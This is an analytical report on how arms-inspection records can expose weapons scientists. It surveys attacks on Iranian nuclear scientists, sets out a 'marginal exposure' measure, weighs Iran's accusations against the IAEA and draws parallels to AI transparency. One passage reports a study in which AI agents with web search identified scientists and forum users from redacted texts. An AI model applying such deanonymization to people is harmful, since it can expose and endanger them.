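# Exposure of weapons scientists' identities through inspection records

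## What inspectors record about people, and which scientists have been attacked

Arms inspectors check what a state has declared about its weapons programmes, so they must collect information about people as well as material, buildings and machines. They need to know who ran a laboratory and who can explain a gap in its accounts. A scientist named in their files may fear that a recruiter, a blackmailer or a killer will one day use the information. In 2011 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, claimed that the International Atomic Energy Agency had made the assassination of nuclear scientists possible by giving Israel their names, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*. Under some proposals for governing advanced AI, states or companies would show one another what they are building, which could also produce lists of the people doing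 the work.

### The inspecting bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, runs safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections used to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a separate body for Iraq, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), to find and destroy the country's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It left nuclear weapons to the IAEA. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A year later, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

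The Security Council's sanctions committees, made up of diplomats from the Council's member states, manage public lists of people and organisations whose assets states must freeze or whose travel they must restrict. A person's entry on such a list is called a sanctions listing. The committees do not carry out inspections, and a person can be listed without having met an inspector.

Inspection bodies differ in their power to demand names. In Iraq, the Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind a state that has not consented. Routine inspections by the IAEA and the OPCW rest on agreements that the inspected state has signed, so the state can more easily refuse requests about its staff.

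### Where names enter the record

Inspectors learn scientists' names most directly from a personnel declaration, a list the inspected state gives them of people who work or once worked on a programme. Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002 gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA the right to a list of everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on Iraq's missile, nuclear, biological or chemical programmes, including staff at the laboratories and factories that served them (full text in Arms Control Association, *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, 2002). The wording sets no minimum seniority, so read literally it covers a retired technician at a missile plant as well as the plant's chief designer.

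Interview notes hold more than a list does. They may record what a scientist did and when, who worked with the scientist, and how willing the scientist was to talk. They can also describe colleagues who have never met an inspector and do not know they have been mentioned. In Iraq, the Council allowed inspectors to question anyone they chose, inside or outside the country, and to help interviewees and their families travel abroad. Inspectors could also hold private interviews, meaning interviews with no Iraqi official present.

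Letters and site paperwork record names incidentally. An inspector who wants to see a particular scientist usually has to ask for that person by name, so the name goes on file even if the state refuses. Iran Watch's *Mohsen Fakhrizadeh* reports that the IAEA asked to question Fakhrizadeh, the physicist widely regarded as the head of Iran's nuclear weapons work, about the Physics Research Center, which he had led, and that Iran refused. Documents that inspectors copy or remove also contain names in signatures and distribution lists, and in Iraq inspectors could seize papers and take them out of the country without being searched. The Security Council itself published the name and post of General Amir Al-Saadi, an adviser in Iraq's Presidential Office, when it annexed a letter to him from the heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA to Resolution 1441. This probably did Al-Saadi little harm, since he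 had already represented Iraq in talks with them in Vienna, but it might have done much more to a laboratory head copied into the same correspondence.

Reports have the widest readership. The IAEA's director general reports on Iran to the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of representatives of member states. The November 2011 report, IAEA (2011), has an annex on possible military work in Iran. It was restricted to the Board until the agency lifted the restriction on 18 November. The report also summarises the agency's exchange of letters with Iran, including the date of a reply, so part of a private correspondence became public. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) is marked "For official use only", yet anyone can download it from the agency's website. A handful of people inside the inspectorate might read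 a name in an interview note, but if the same name appears in a Board report, its readers include governments hostile to the state under inspection.

### Why inspectors want people as well as sites

States can move equipment and burn papers, and Resolution 1441 guarded against Iraq doing either. It let inspectors declare exclusion zones around a site, inside which Iraq had to suspend ground and air movement, and the annexed letter barred Iraq from destroying relevant records unless inspectors were present. No comparable order can secure what an engineer remembers, but the engineer cannot deliberately erase it either.

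Some of what the engineer knows was never on paper, because people gain it by doing the job and cannot fully write it down. Philosophers of science call this tacit knowledge. A drawing of a centrifuge cascade, the linked chain of machines that enriches uranium, shows a newcomer what to build, but learning why the cascade keeps failing takes years at the plant. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* recounts how the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995. They argued that if one generation of designers stopped passing its experience to the next, the weapons could in effect become uninvented, and that building them later would be more like inventing them than copying them.

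Sources disagree about how far this holds for Iran. After Israel killed a group of senior scientists in June 2025, one Iranian official said that hundreds of others could take their places. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five, conceded that replacing them would take time. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, published by the US-based Institute for Science and International Security, cites both remarks and considers it likely that only a few people understood how the most sensitive parts of the weapons work fitted together. Al Majalla judges that the killings set Iran back years but did not stop knowledge from being passed on. Inspectors need a long list of names if hundreds of people share the vital knowledge. If only a few people hold it, a short list is enough, but every name on it is valuable.

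Inspectors also use interviews to test declarations. If a state declares that a laboratory closed in a given year and that two engineers worked there, inspectors can question the engineers separately about the same months and compare the dates, quantities and suppliers that each recalls. If the accounts differ from each other or from the declaration, the inspectors know which records to ask for and which building to visit next. In Iraq's case, the Security Council had decided that false statements or omissions in a declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further material breach. In Iran, the IAEA often could not make such comparisons. The UK government complained that Iran had not given the agency all the documents or the access to individuals needed to resolve its questions about possible military work.

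### Iran's nuclear programme in outline

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) runs the country's civil nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors in Iran mainly inspect its enrichment plants and reactors. In the early 2000s Fakhrizadeh led the AMAD Plan, a secret project to develop nuclear weapons, which officially ended in 2003 or 2004. He later founded the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, its Persian acronym), which Western governments and Israel regard as AMAD's successor. Iran denies that it has ever sought a bomb. The IAEA assessed, and restated in IAEA (2018), that Iran had an organisational structure suitable for coordinating weapons-related work before the end of 2003, and that any later work was uncoordinated. It also reported in 2015 that it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Some people worked on both the civil and military sides.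 Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a nuclear physicist, worked on AMAD's neutron initiator, the component that starts the chain reaction, and headed the AEOI from 2011 to 2013. Iran Watch's *Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani* also lists posts at several universities and research institutes.

The Institute for Science and International Security takes a darker view of the period after 2003 than the IAEA does, based largely on evidence about staff. It quotes minutes of meetings in August and September 2003 at which AMAD's leaders planned how to shrink the project and hide what remained. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, who ran the project's diagnostics, told the others that the number of personnel would not fall. Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physicist, wanted to be sure of keeping the "quality staff". The minutes come from an archive that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 and that Iran has dismissed as a fabrication.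 If the minutes are genuine, they describe the situation in which inspectors most need people's names, because the organisation has changed its title and premises and can be traced only through its staff.

### Attacks on Iranian nuclear scientists since 2007

Until 2025 no government accepted responsibility for killing these scientists. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, denied any American role, and Israel usually neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Reporters with sources in Western and Israeli intelligence repeatedly attributed the attacks to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Iran's prosecutions are weaker evidence than they seem. Western officials accepted one televised confession as genuine, but Maziyar Ebrahimi, another man Iran had accused, later told the BBC that his interrogators had tortured him into confessing.

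The position changed with the twelve-day war of June 2025. In a statement that the Israeli government published, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that Israel had "eliminated Iran's leading nuclear scientists". Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and that day the Israel Defense Forces, in IDF (2026), named SPND's chairman and a former chairman among the dead. Two news reports cover the killings of the following month: Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026) and a CNN story by Salem and Shalev, *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe...*

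| Name | Date | Post | Method | Outcome | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardeshir Hosseinpour (disputed case) | 15 January 2007 | Professor at Shiraz University, specialist in electromagnetism | First reports: fumes from a faulty gas fire. Later claims: gas or radiation poisoning | Died; killing unconfirmed | Mossad in one account, Iran's Revolutionary Guards in another |
| Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | 12 January 2010 | Professor of physics, University of Tehran | Remote-controlled bomb on a parked motorcycle | Died | Iran blames Israel and the US |
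| Majid Shahriari | 29 November 2010 | Nuclear engineer, Shahid Beheshti University | Bomb fixed to his car by a motorcyclist | Died; wife injured | Iran blames Israel and the US |
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | 29 November 2010 | Professor, Shahid Beheshti University | Bomb fixed to his car by a motorcyclist | Survived with injuries; wife injured | Iran blames Israel and the US |
| Darioush Rezaeinejad (role disputed) | 23 July 2011 | Postgraduate student of electrical engineering | Gunmen on motorcycles | Died; wife wounded | Mossad, according to *Der Spiegel*; Iran blames Israel and the US |
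| Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | 11 January 2012 | Deputy for commerce at the Natanz enrichment site | Magnetic bomb on his car | Died | Mossad, according to Western intelligence sources |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | 27 November 2020 | Founder of SPND, former leader of AMAD | Remote-controlled machine gun | Died | Iran blames Israel, as do most outside accounts |
| Eleven scientists on an Israeli military list, including Abbasi-Davani and Tehranchi; 19 dead identified in all | 13–24 June 2025 | All eleven with past or present ties to SPND; ten with university posts | Air strikes, many on homes | Died, with many relatives | Israel, which acknowledges it |
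| Hossein Jabal Amelian and Reza Mozaffari-Nia | 28 February 2026 | Chairman and former chairman of SPND | Air strike on a meeting of officials in Tehran | Died | Israel, which acknowledges it |
| Mohammad Reza Kia | March 2026 | Nuclear engineer, formerly a doctoral candidate at Amirkabir University | Wartime attack, details obscure | Died | Israel and the US, according to Salem and Shalev |
| Hossein Zaki Dizaji | 25 March 2026 | Professor at Imam Hossein University | Air strike in Tehran | Died | Israeli-US air campaign |
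| Ali Fouladvand | 28 March 2026 | Head of research at SPND | Air strike on Borujerd | Died, with relatives | Israeli-US air campaign |

Hosseinpour's death may not have been an attack. The claim that Mossad killed him came from Stratfor, an American private intelligence firm, which cited unnamed sources close to Israeli intelligence. In a 2014 interview arranged by an Iranian opposition group, his sister blamed the Revolutionary Guards, saying he had refused to work on enrichment for weapons. No public evidence settles who, if anyone, killed him. Rezaeinejad was certainly killed, but reports disagree about his work. Radio Zamaneh described him as a graduate student with no part in the nuclear programme, while other reports placed him at a national security research facility.

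These doubts explain part of the disagreement over totals. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six scientists killed before June 2025, which matches the table only if Hosseinpour is one of them. Al Majalla reports that Mossad killed five between 2010 and 2012. Attackers targeted five men in those years and killed four; Abbasi-Davani survived.

Counts of the scientists killed in June 2025 vary, and eleven is the safer number for deliberate attacks on weapons scientists. Al Majalla reports that Israel killed nine senior scientists simultaneously as they slept at home, and a tenth within hours. It counts at least 14 killed during the war, and some estimates approach 20. The Institute identified 19 dead but could link only the eleven on Israel's list to AMAD or SPND. Nine of those eleven had worked on AMAD, and their average age was 60. The names of the other eight came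 from Iranian media reports, and one of them was the wife of a man on the list.

The record for 2026 is thinner, and much of it consists of wartime claims. Iranian descriptions of victims' jobs are weak evidence, since Iranian media called Fouladvand an ordinary citizen when they reported his death, even though he had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife. DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) reports that Netanyahu claimed on 12 March that Israel had killed a senior nuclear scientist, and later that two more had died. The same article includes Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber among those killed "in recent months", although he is on the list from June 2025. On 9 July, a few weeks after a deal to halt the war was announced (AFP, *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war*, 2026), Netanyahu said that 20 nuclear experts had been killed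 over the past year, according to *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026), a bulletin from China's state broadcaster, CCTV. Israel's eleven from 2025 and the five people in the table for 2026 make sixteen, so the figure of 20 is plausible if it includes the June 2025 deaths but hard to match to names otherwise.

By then Israel had also widened its aims. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets included laboratory workers and "the ranks that could replace them", well below the level of Fakhrizadeh or Abbasi-Davani. Kia seems to fit that description. The reporters found little about him beyond a few research papers, an inactive social media page and his years as a doctoral candidate.

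The deaths of two AI researchers have also been raised in this context, but neither is good evidence of a campaign against the field. One was a prominent AI expert among the 19 killed in June 2025, but the Institute thinks an explosion in a neighbouring building may have killed him by chance. The other was Ali Ehsanian, who died in Nice in 2026. Iran's Press TV accused Israel of killing him as part of a strategy of "scientific decapitation", but *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) noted that the circumstances of his death were not public.

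## What it means for a record to expose someone

The attackers in these cases found their targets, but that is not evidence that an inspector's file helped them. Here, a record exposes someone if it helps an adversary identify them, learn their role, find them, or select them as a target over others.

Suppose a metallurgist teaches at a university and works two days a week at a military laboratory. Adversaries identify her when they learn her name or any other detail that fits only her. They learn her role when they discover that she casts weapon parts at the laboratory; until then, she is one metallurgist among many. To find her, they need to know her address, car or timetable. To select her, they must judge that losing her would hurt the programme more than losing one of her forty colleagues or, if they are recruiting, that she is the most likely to talk.

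Inspection records help an adversary with some tasks more than others. A personnel declaration mainly identifies people, and site paperwork may help to find them. Interview notes may show who solved the hardest problem or who resents the director, which is more useful for recruiting scientists than for killing them. Few of these records would include a scientist's route to work, so an attacker who had them would probably still need informers or surveillance. A record also helps an adversary only if it contains something they didn't already know. An intelligence service that has known a metallurgist's address for years learns nothing from seeing it again, but one line about her work at the laboratory could lead to her death.

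A record can also expose people it does not mention. Statisticians who protect survey data call this inferential disclosure. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) gives the example of a dataset showing that 99 of 100 people in a zip code smoke, which lets anyone guess that a particular resident smokes too. Similarly, a list showing that a whole department worked on warheads exposes the one member whose name the state left off.

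### Marginal exposure

Marginal exposure is the part of a person's risk that a given record adds:

**Marginal exposure = P(harm | record and other sources) − P(harm | other sources alone)**

P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given that the adversary has". Harm has to be a specific event within a set period, such as murder within five years or attempted blackmail within one year, because a record that greatly helps a blackmailer may hardly help a killer. "Other sources" covers everything else the adversary has or could get, including publications, social media, spies, intercepted calls, stolen files and other governments' lists. The result can be negative, because a document showing that the metallurgist left the laboratory years ago might take her off a target list.

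The idea goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who proposed in 1977 that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. The closest published measure to the formula comes from US Census Bureau researchers. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) describes measuring an attacker's probability of guessing a secret before and after a data release, then taking the difference or ratio. This measures only what the attacker believes, whereas marginal exposure also accounts for what the attacker does, since an adversary may become certain of someone's role and have no wish to harm them.

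Exposure is better measured by how much a record adds to a person's risk than by how many times it multiplies that risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that the same percentage rise means far more deaths when the cause is heart attacks than when it is sharks. Similarly, a list that doubles a technician's risk from one in a million to two in a million does less damage than one that raises a director's risk from 10% to 12%.

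The two terms have to describe the same person facing the same adversary, with only the record changed. Intelligence services go after files on people they already suspect, so scientists whose files they hold would be harmed more often than other scientists even if the files added nothing. Comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute that difference to the files. Similarly, a programme's famous director may be in more danger than anyone else on a staff list, though the list adds almost nothing to that danger. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork making the same distinction for databases. Under her standard, a bad disclosure can still happen to someone, but the presence of that person's data will not cause it.

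The formula also assumes that the adversary has the record. The risk added by creating a record is therefore the formula's result multiplied by the chance that the adversary gets it, which is close to one for a published report and may be small for a locked file. If a confidential list would add 2 percentage points to the chance of harm once the adversary had it, and there is a 10 percent chance that the adversary steals it, creating the list adds 0.2 percentage points.

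"Other sources alone" is the hardest term to estimate, partly because adversaries have access to different sources. Jarmin and colleagues warn against considering only one kind of attacker. An agency that considers only a company like Amazon, which already holds millions of addresses and purchase histories, might conclude that publishing such details is harmless because they are "already out there", even though other attackers do not have them. A foreign service with an agent inside the ministry may learn nothing new from a staff list, but an armed group with an internet connection could never have compiled that list itself.

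The baseline can also rise gradually. AI policy uses the same subtraction, called "marginal risk", usually to ask what an openly released model adds to the tools people already have. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk, each measured against the last, add up to a large one. Suppose a state gives inspectors a staff list, then copies of site passes, then interview notes. Each may look harmless when measured against what the state has already handed over, but together they describe a person completely. The inspectorate's records therefore need to be measured as a whole, against a baseline in which it holds none of them.

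No design can guarantee zero marginal exposure. Dwork proved that any informative release will teach something new about some individual to someone with the right outside knowledge, so Dalenius's goal cannot be met. A positive marginal exposure does not settle whether inspectors should keep a record, because it does not account for the record's benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives the same caution about marginal risk in AI.

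### Names, confirmations and leaks

A record may still identify someone after their name is removed. An identifying description is a set of details that lets a reader work out who an unnamed person is. It can be short. Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, showed that zip code, birth date and gender single out 87% of Americans. Longer descriptions used to offer some protection because following them up took hours of skilled work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that protection is left. They gave AI agents with web search partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists about their past research. The agents correctly identified nine, got two wrong and otherwise declined to answer, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not fully verify them. In a larger test on users of the forum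 Hacker News, the agents identified 226 of 338 people from profiles stripped of names and handles, for one to four dollars each. Those users had openly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who hide. A weapons scientist who publishes little would be harder still to find. But a description such as "a former head of explosives testing who trained abroad" may fit only one person in a small programme, so inspectors should treat it as they would a name.

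Confirming a suspicion is different from revealing something new, and lawyers disagree about how much harm it adds. In *Wilson v. CIA* (2009), the Second Circuit, a US appeals court, considered the memoir of Valerie Plame Wilson, a covert CIA officer whose job a newspaper columnist had revealed. The court held that even widespread public discussion of a secret does not count as official disclosure. It reasoned that foreign governments can often ignore a rumour but may feel compelled to retaliate once the agency itself confirms it. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 2022 in a case about a suspected CIA prison in Poland. The *Supreme Court Report* (2022) from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, quotes the Court's reasoning that official confirmation differs in kind from press speculation because it "leaves virtually no doubt". Courthouse News reported that Justice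 Neil Gorsuch, who dissented, found nothing in the record to suggest that acknowledging what the world already knew would do further harm.

Both courts were thinking about relations between governments, and an assassin does not need an official statement, but their point about removing doubt still applies. A planner who is 60% sure that a professor runs the weapons work may hold back, since killing the wrong person wastes agents and warns the right one. An inspector's report could remove that hesitation, but it would make little difference to a planner who was already 95% sure.

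Publication puts a record in front of every adversary at once, including those with no spies, and newspapers copy it, so withdrawing the original later achieves little. A confidential record reaches an adversary only through theft, a leak that breaks the rules, or lawful sharing with a member state entitled to read it. The Wilson ruling shows that the law may not treat such sharing as disclosure. The CIA had mistakenly posted Wilson an unmarked letter containing her classified dates of service, and she let a congressman publish it. The court held that sending her the letter was not disclosure, since she already knew the dates and had signed a secrecy agreement. By that reasoning, an inspectorate that shows a list of scientists to an entitled government has disclosed nothing, but the scientists are no safer if that government's intelligence service is looking for them. Punishing leakers does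 nothing to prevent this, because the rules allow the sharing.

### Four invented cases

An inspection report might name a professor whom her university's website already lists, with a photograph and an office number. If the report mentions only that she met inspectors at a conference, its marginal exposure is close to zero. If it names her in a chapter on warhead design, it adds her role, which the website did not give. The fact that her name was already public answers a complaint about identification, but not one about the other three gains.

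In the next case, spies copy a ministry's secret staff list, and two years later they steal the inspectorate's copy. The second theft is a serious breach, but it adds almost nothing to the danger the staff were already in. It may add a little, because the match suggests that the first list was genuine, and the newer copy includes staff who have joined since.

Suppose an inspectorate compiles a list of forty scientists from theses, patents and conference programmes. The information in it was already public, but the list still saves an adversary months of searching and lets them compare the forty people side by side. How much the list adds to their exposure depends on how hard the search would be without it. If AI agents can do that search for a few dollars a name, the list adds less than it once did, but the scientists are in more danger whether or not it exists.

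Finally, inspectors write to a government asking to interview three of those forty people. An adversary who reads the letter learns no new names, but does learn which three the inspectors think important. The letter helps only with selection, yet it may be the most valuable thing in the file. It may also mislead, since inspectors sometimes ask for a junior engineer who is willing to talk rather than a director who is not. If the adversary can manage only three attacks, the letter may not raise the number of deaths, but it would shift the risk from the other 37 people onto these three.

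### Iran's argument in five premises

Iranian officials have made the accusation in several versions, which share a structure:

1. The record held the victim's identity.
2. The attacker obtained the record.
3. The attacker lacked the information otherwise.
4. The information contributed to the attack.
5. The inspecting body is therefore responsible.

The first premise is the easiest to check. It requires a document, dated before the attack, that names the person or describes them well enough to identify them. The IAEA's November 2011 report names Abbasi-Davani in its account of meetings and letters, but the bomb that wounded him exploded a year earlier.

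How hard the next two premises are to prove depends on which record Iran means. In 2011 Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's envoy to the IAEA, complained that publishing the names "has made them targets", according to *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011). For a published report, the second premise needs almost no proof, since anyone can read it. The third is difficult to prove, and Soltanieh weakened it by noting in his own letter that the names had also appeared on American and European sanctions lists, as Energia.gr reported in *Iran accuses IAEA of endangering scientists lives*. Two months later Iran's deputy UN ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, pointed to IAEA interviews with scientists as well as the Security Council's sanctions list, according to RFE/RL. For confidential interviews, the second premise is harder to prove, because Iran would have to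 show that the attacker saw the notes. The third is easier, because an attacker might well have had no other source for what a scientist told inspectors.

Access logs, a defector's testimony or a copy in the attacker's own files could show that the attacker obtained the record. A distinctive mistake could too. If inspectors misspelled a name or recorded an old job title, and the same error appeared in a target list, the list probably came from their file. Proving that nobody obtained a record is much harder, because a skilled theft may leave no trace. The third premise fails if an earlier, independent source identified the scientist, such as a sanctions list, a scientific paper or an informer in the laboratory.

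As worded, though, the third premise is stronger than the argument needs. An attacker who already had the name may still have gained confirmation or a sense of priority, and marginal exposure counts that as a matter of degree. The subtraction can also miss a source's contribution. If a spy and an inspection report both supply the same fact, and either would have been enough, the attack still happens when only one is removed. Each source therefore scores zero, although the victim would have lived without either.

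The fourth premise concerns whether the record played a part in a particular attack. Marginal exposure cannot settle this because it concerns only the risk beforehand, and a report can raise a scientist's risk yet play no part in the eventual killing. Testimony from a planner would be the best evidence that a report did contribute. A target list that follows the order of an inspection document, or includes people whom no other source treats as important, would be weaker but useful evidence. Proof that the attacker chose the victim before the record existed would disprove the premise.

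Responsibility does not follow from the first four premises, despite the "therefore". An inspecting body can contribute to a death without deserving blame, for instance if it took every reasonable care with a name and a thief still stole it. It can also deserve blame when nobody is hurt, for instance if it leaves a staff list on an open server. Blame requires a duty, a breach of it, and harm that the body could have foreseen and avoided. Iran did allege a breach. Soltanieh argued that naming scientists violated the country's safeguards agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA report threatens lives of Iranian scientists*, and he reserved a right to seek damages, as The Jewish Chronicle reported. The Wilson ruling shows how a court can separate these questions, since the judges accepted that the CIA may have been negligent with its letter but still refused to treat the later publication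 as the agency's act. However, that case was about censoring a book and does not settle liability for a killing.

Ahmadinejad's charge of a deliberate handover, reported by Radio Zamaneh, would be the most damning version. If true, it would establish the second premise and most of the case for blame. It also needs the strongest evidence, because it alleges intent as well as access. Iran still makes accusations of this kind. In November 2026 the head of its atomic energy organisation accused the IAEA's director general of passing information to the country's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

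Applying the argument to AI requires a sixth premise, that an AI transparency arrangement that names researchers would expose them as these records are said to have exposed nuclear scientists. This premise holds only if an adversary wants to harm or recruit particular AI researchers and the record adds to what that adversary can already find. Evidence that researchers' names and specialities are already public would weaken the premise, while evidence that a declaration would single out the few people a secret project depends on would strengthen it. The premise could hold even if Iran is wrong about the IAEA, because an AI declaration might contain details that no safeguards report ever did, and it could fail even if Iran is right.

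## Iran's accusations against the IAEA, and the agency's replies

In December 2010, less than a week after bombs killed Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, Iran's intelligence minister, Heidar Moslehi, accused the IAEA of employing spies. He told state television that some of the inspectors it sent worked for intelligence services, and that the agency must answer for it. He did not elaborate or identify any of them, according to an Associated Press story in Asharq Al-Awsat. He blamed Mossad, the CIA and Britain's MI6 for the bombs, but did not make clear what an inspector might have contributed to the attacks.

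The charge included no name, date or document, so nobody outside Iran could check it. That season, Iran also complained more specifically about what the agency published. It wanted the agency to inspect its plants without publishing details such as how many centrifuges were running or how much uranium Iran held. Within a year, Iran had extended this complaint to information about people.

### The November 2011 report and Soltanieh's letter

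On 8 November 2011 the director general, Yukiya Amano, sent the Board of Governors the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), with an annex explaining why the agency suspected Iran of weapons work. The text of the annex names one Iranian scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom it identifies as executive officer of the AMAD Plan. It also lists his later posts, first at a defence ministry body called SADAT and then, from mid-2008, as head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran. It adds that, according to a member state, he moved his operations in February 2011 to the Modjeh site, next to the university, where he led SPND.

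The agency followed one man because it believed that some of AMAD's activities had resumed under new organisations, and the strongest sign of continuity was that the same person ran each of them. It could have written "the same official" instead of his name. That would have hidden his identity from a casual reader, but an intelligence service that already knew who had led AMAD would have recognised him at once.

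The annex refers to other people without naming them. Iran had given the agency a paper on fast-acting detonators that two Iranian researchers presented at a conference in Iran in 2005. The agency added that the pair published a similar paper at an international conference later that year, and a footnote gives their affiliations as Malek Ashtar University and the Air Defence Industries Group of Tehran. Anyone who searched that year's conference proceedings could probably have found their names, but the annex placed their paper in a discussion of how to set off a nuclear weapon.

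The annex's most revealing description is of a foreign expert whom it does not name. According to the agency, he had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme and was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly to help make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds formed in explosions. He also lectured on explosion physics. The agency had met him and read his publications, one of which helped it confirm the dimensions of an explosives chamber at the Parchin military complex. Few people could have fitted this description, and the press soon identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, whom the Institute for Science and International Security describes as a former Soviet nuclear weapons expert.

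The agency also mentioned groups of researchers at Shahid Beheshti and Amirkabir universities who had published on neutron transport, the study of how neutrons move through materials. This description is much looser and could apply to much of a nuclear engineering department, since, as the agency noted, such work is common in reactor physics.

Soltanieh's letter of 16 November accused Amano of making Iranian scientists targets and referred to "names" in the plural. Kreider and Momtaz counted one named scientist and allusions to researchers at three universities. Soltanieh may have been including Abbasi-Davani, whom the main report mentions as head of the AEOI, or treating the descriptions as names, which would be fair at least in Danilenko's case. According to Energia.gr, he also held Amano accountable for any sabotage at the locations in the report. The IAEA declined to comment on whether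 it had put anyone at risk.

Soltanieh wrote two days before the agency formally published the report. Much of the content leaked to Western media before its release, The Jewish Chronicle reported. The agency had also sent the report to the Security Council with a covering note (Amano 2011, *Letter dated 8 November 2011 from the Director General*), and the Council's president circulated it to the members. The United States and Britain, two of the countries Iran accused of killing its scientists, therefore received the annex through official channels, regardless of who leaked it to the newspapers.

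In its formal commentary of 18 November on the report, Iran also accuses Amano of breaching confidentiality, but over different material. The agency circulated the commentary in several languages, in French as the IAEA's *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2012). In the paragraph on confidentiality, which does not mention scientists, Iran objects to the publication of centrifuge numbers and quantities of nuclear material, and complains that a website posted the report with its own calculations almost as soon as it appeared. Iran objected not only to the naming of people but to the agency publishing almost anything it learned during inspections.

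### Ahmadi Roshan and "We do not know him"

Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, the manager at Natanz, died less than two months after the annex became public. Eight days after his death, Iran told the Security Council that he had recently met IAEA inspectors. The same statement cast suspicion on the Council's sanctions list and on IAEA interviews. The Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* attributes the statement to the deputy ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, while Democracy Now!'s *Iran* (2012) attributes it to his superior, Mohammad Khazaee.

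The agency's spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, wrote in reply, "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." Her first statement fits the November 2011 report, whose text does not mention Ahmadi Roshan. Her second is harder to reconcile with Iran's account. Inspectors visited Natanz regularly and could have met a manager there without anyone in Vienna recognising his name. Tudor may also have checked only the agency's reports and interview files, not its inspectors' notebooks. In the passages that news outlets quoted, Iran gave no date or place for the meeting, either of which would have let the agency check.

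Even if the meeting took place, it is weak evidence of a leak. Natanz was under safeguards, so many of its staff must have dealt with inspectors, and nearly all of them survived. The other half of the accusation is wrong, because Ahmadi Roshan was not on the Council's sanctions list.

Iran also pursued the matter in Vienna. In February 2012 the agency received notes from Soltanieh deploring the assassination. Iran Watch has catalogued them under the title *Communication dated 9 February 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012).

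### Abbasi-Davani's speech and a book from Fars

Abbasi-Davani, who had survived one of the attacks, made the next accusation in September 2012, when he was head of the AEOI. He told the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, that "Terrorists and saboteurs might have intruded the Agency" and might be making decisions there covertly, according to *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi* (2012).

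Most of Abbasi-Davani's evidence concerned facilities. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant on 17 August, and that an inspector had asked for an unannounced visit early the next morning. He asked who other than an inspector could have got in so quickly to record the damage. He also argued that saboteurs could use the agency's reports on centrifuge numbers to choose targets and check whether their attacks had worked. In May he had shown Amano a device with explosives hidden inside it and asked him to stop publishing such details, but the next report contained more of them.

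The timing of the Fordow inspection proves little. The agency used unannounced inspections to catch a state unprepared, so sooner or later one would fall close to an act of sabotage. If the agency had just heard of an explosion near a plant holding enriched uranium, it would also have had an innocent reason to send someone. Iran's point about feedback is stronger, because a published count of working centrifuges helps a saboteur judge the results of an attack, whatever the agency intends.

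Abbasi-Davani's one new claim about people was that terrorists had targeted other specialists, including "negotiators with the Agency", and that Iran's security services had arrested the attackers in time. If true, this would suggest that dealing with the IAEA drew attackers' attention. But he named none of the intended victims, and the negotiators would naturally have been senior experts, who would have been attractive targets anyway.

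Amano said nothing publicly for some weeks. When a questioner in London raised the accusation, he replied, "This is baseless." Iran Times reports that he remarked that an official answer can lend dignity to a claim that does not deserve it, then denied that the agency was involved in such activities. He did not explain how the agency had checked. Abbasi-Davani had offered little to check, and had told the conference that Iran presumed everyone innocent until proven otherwise.

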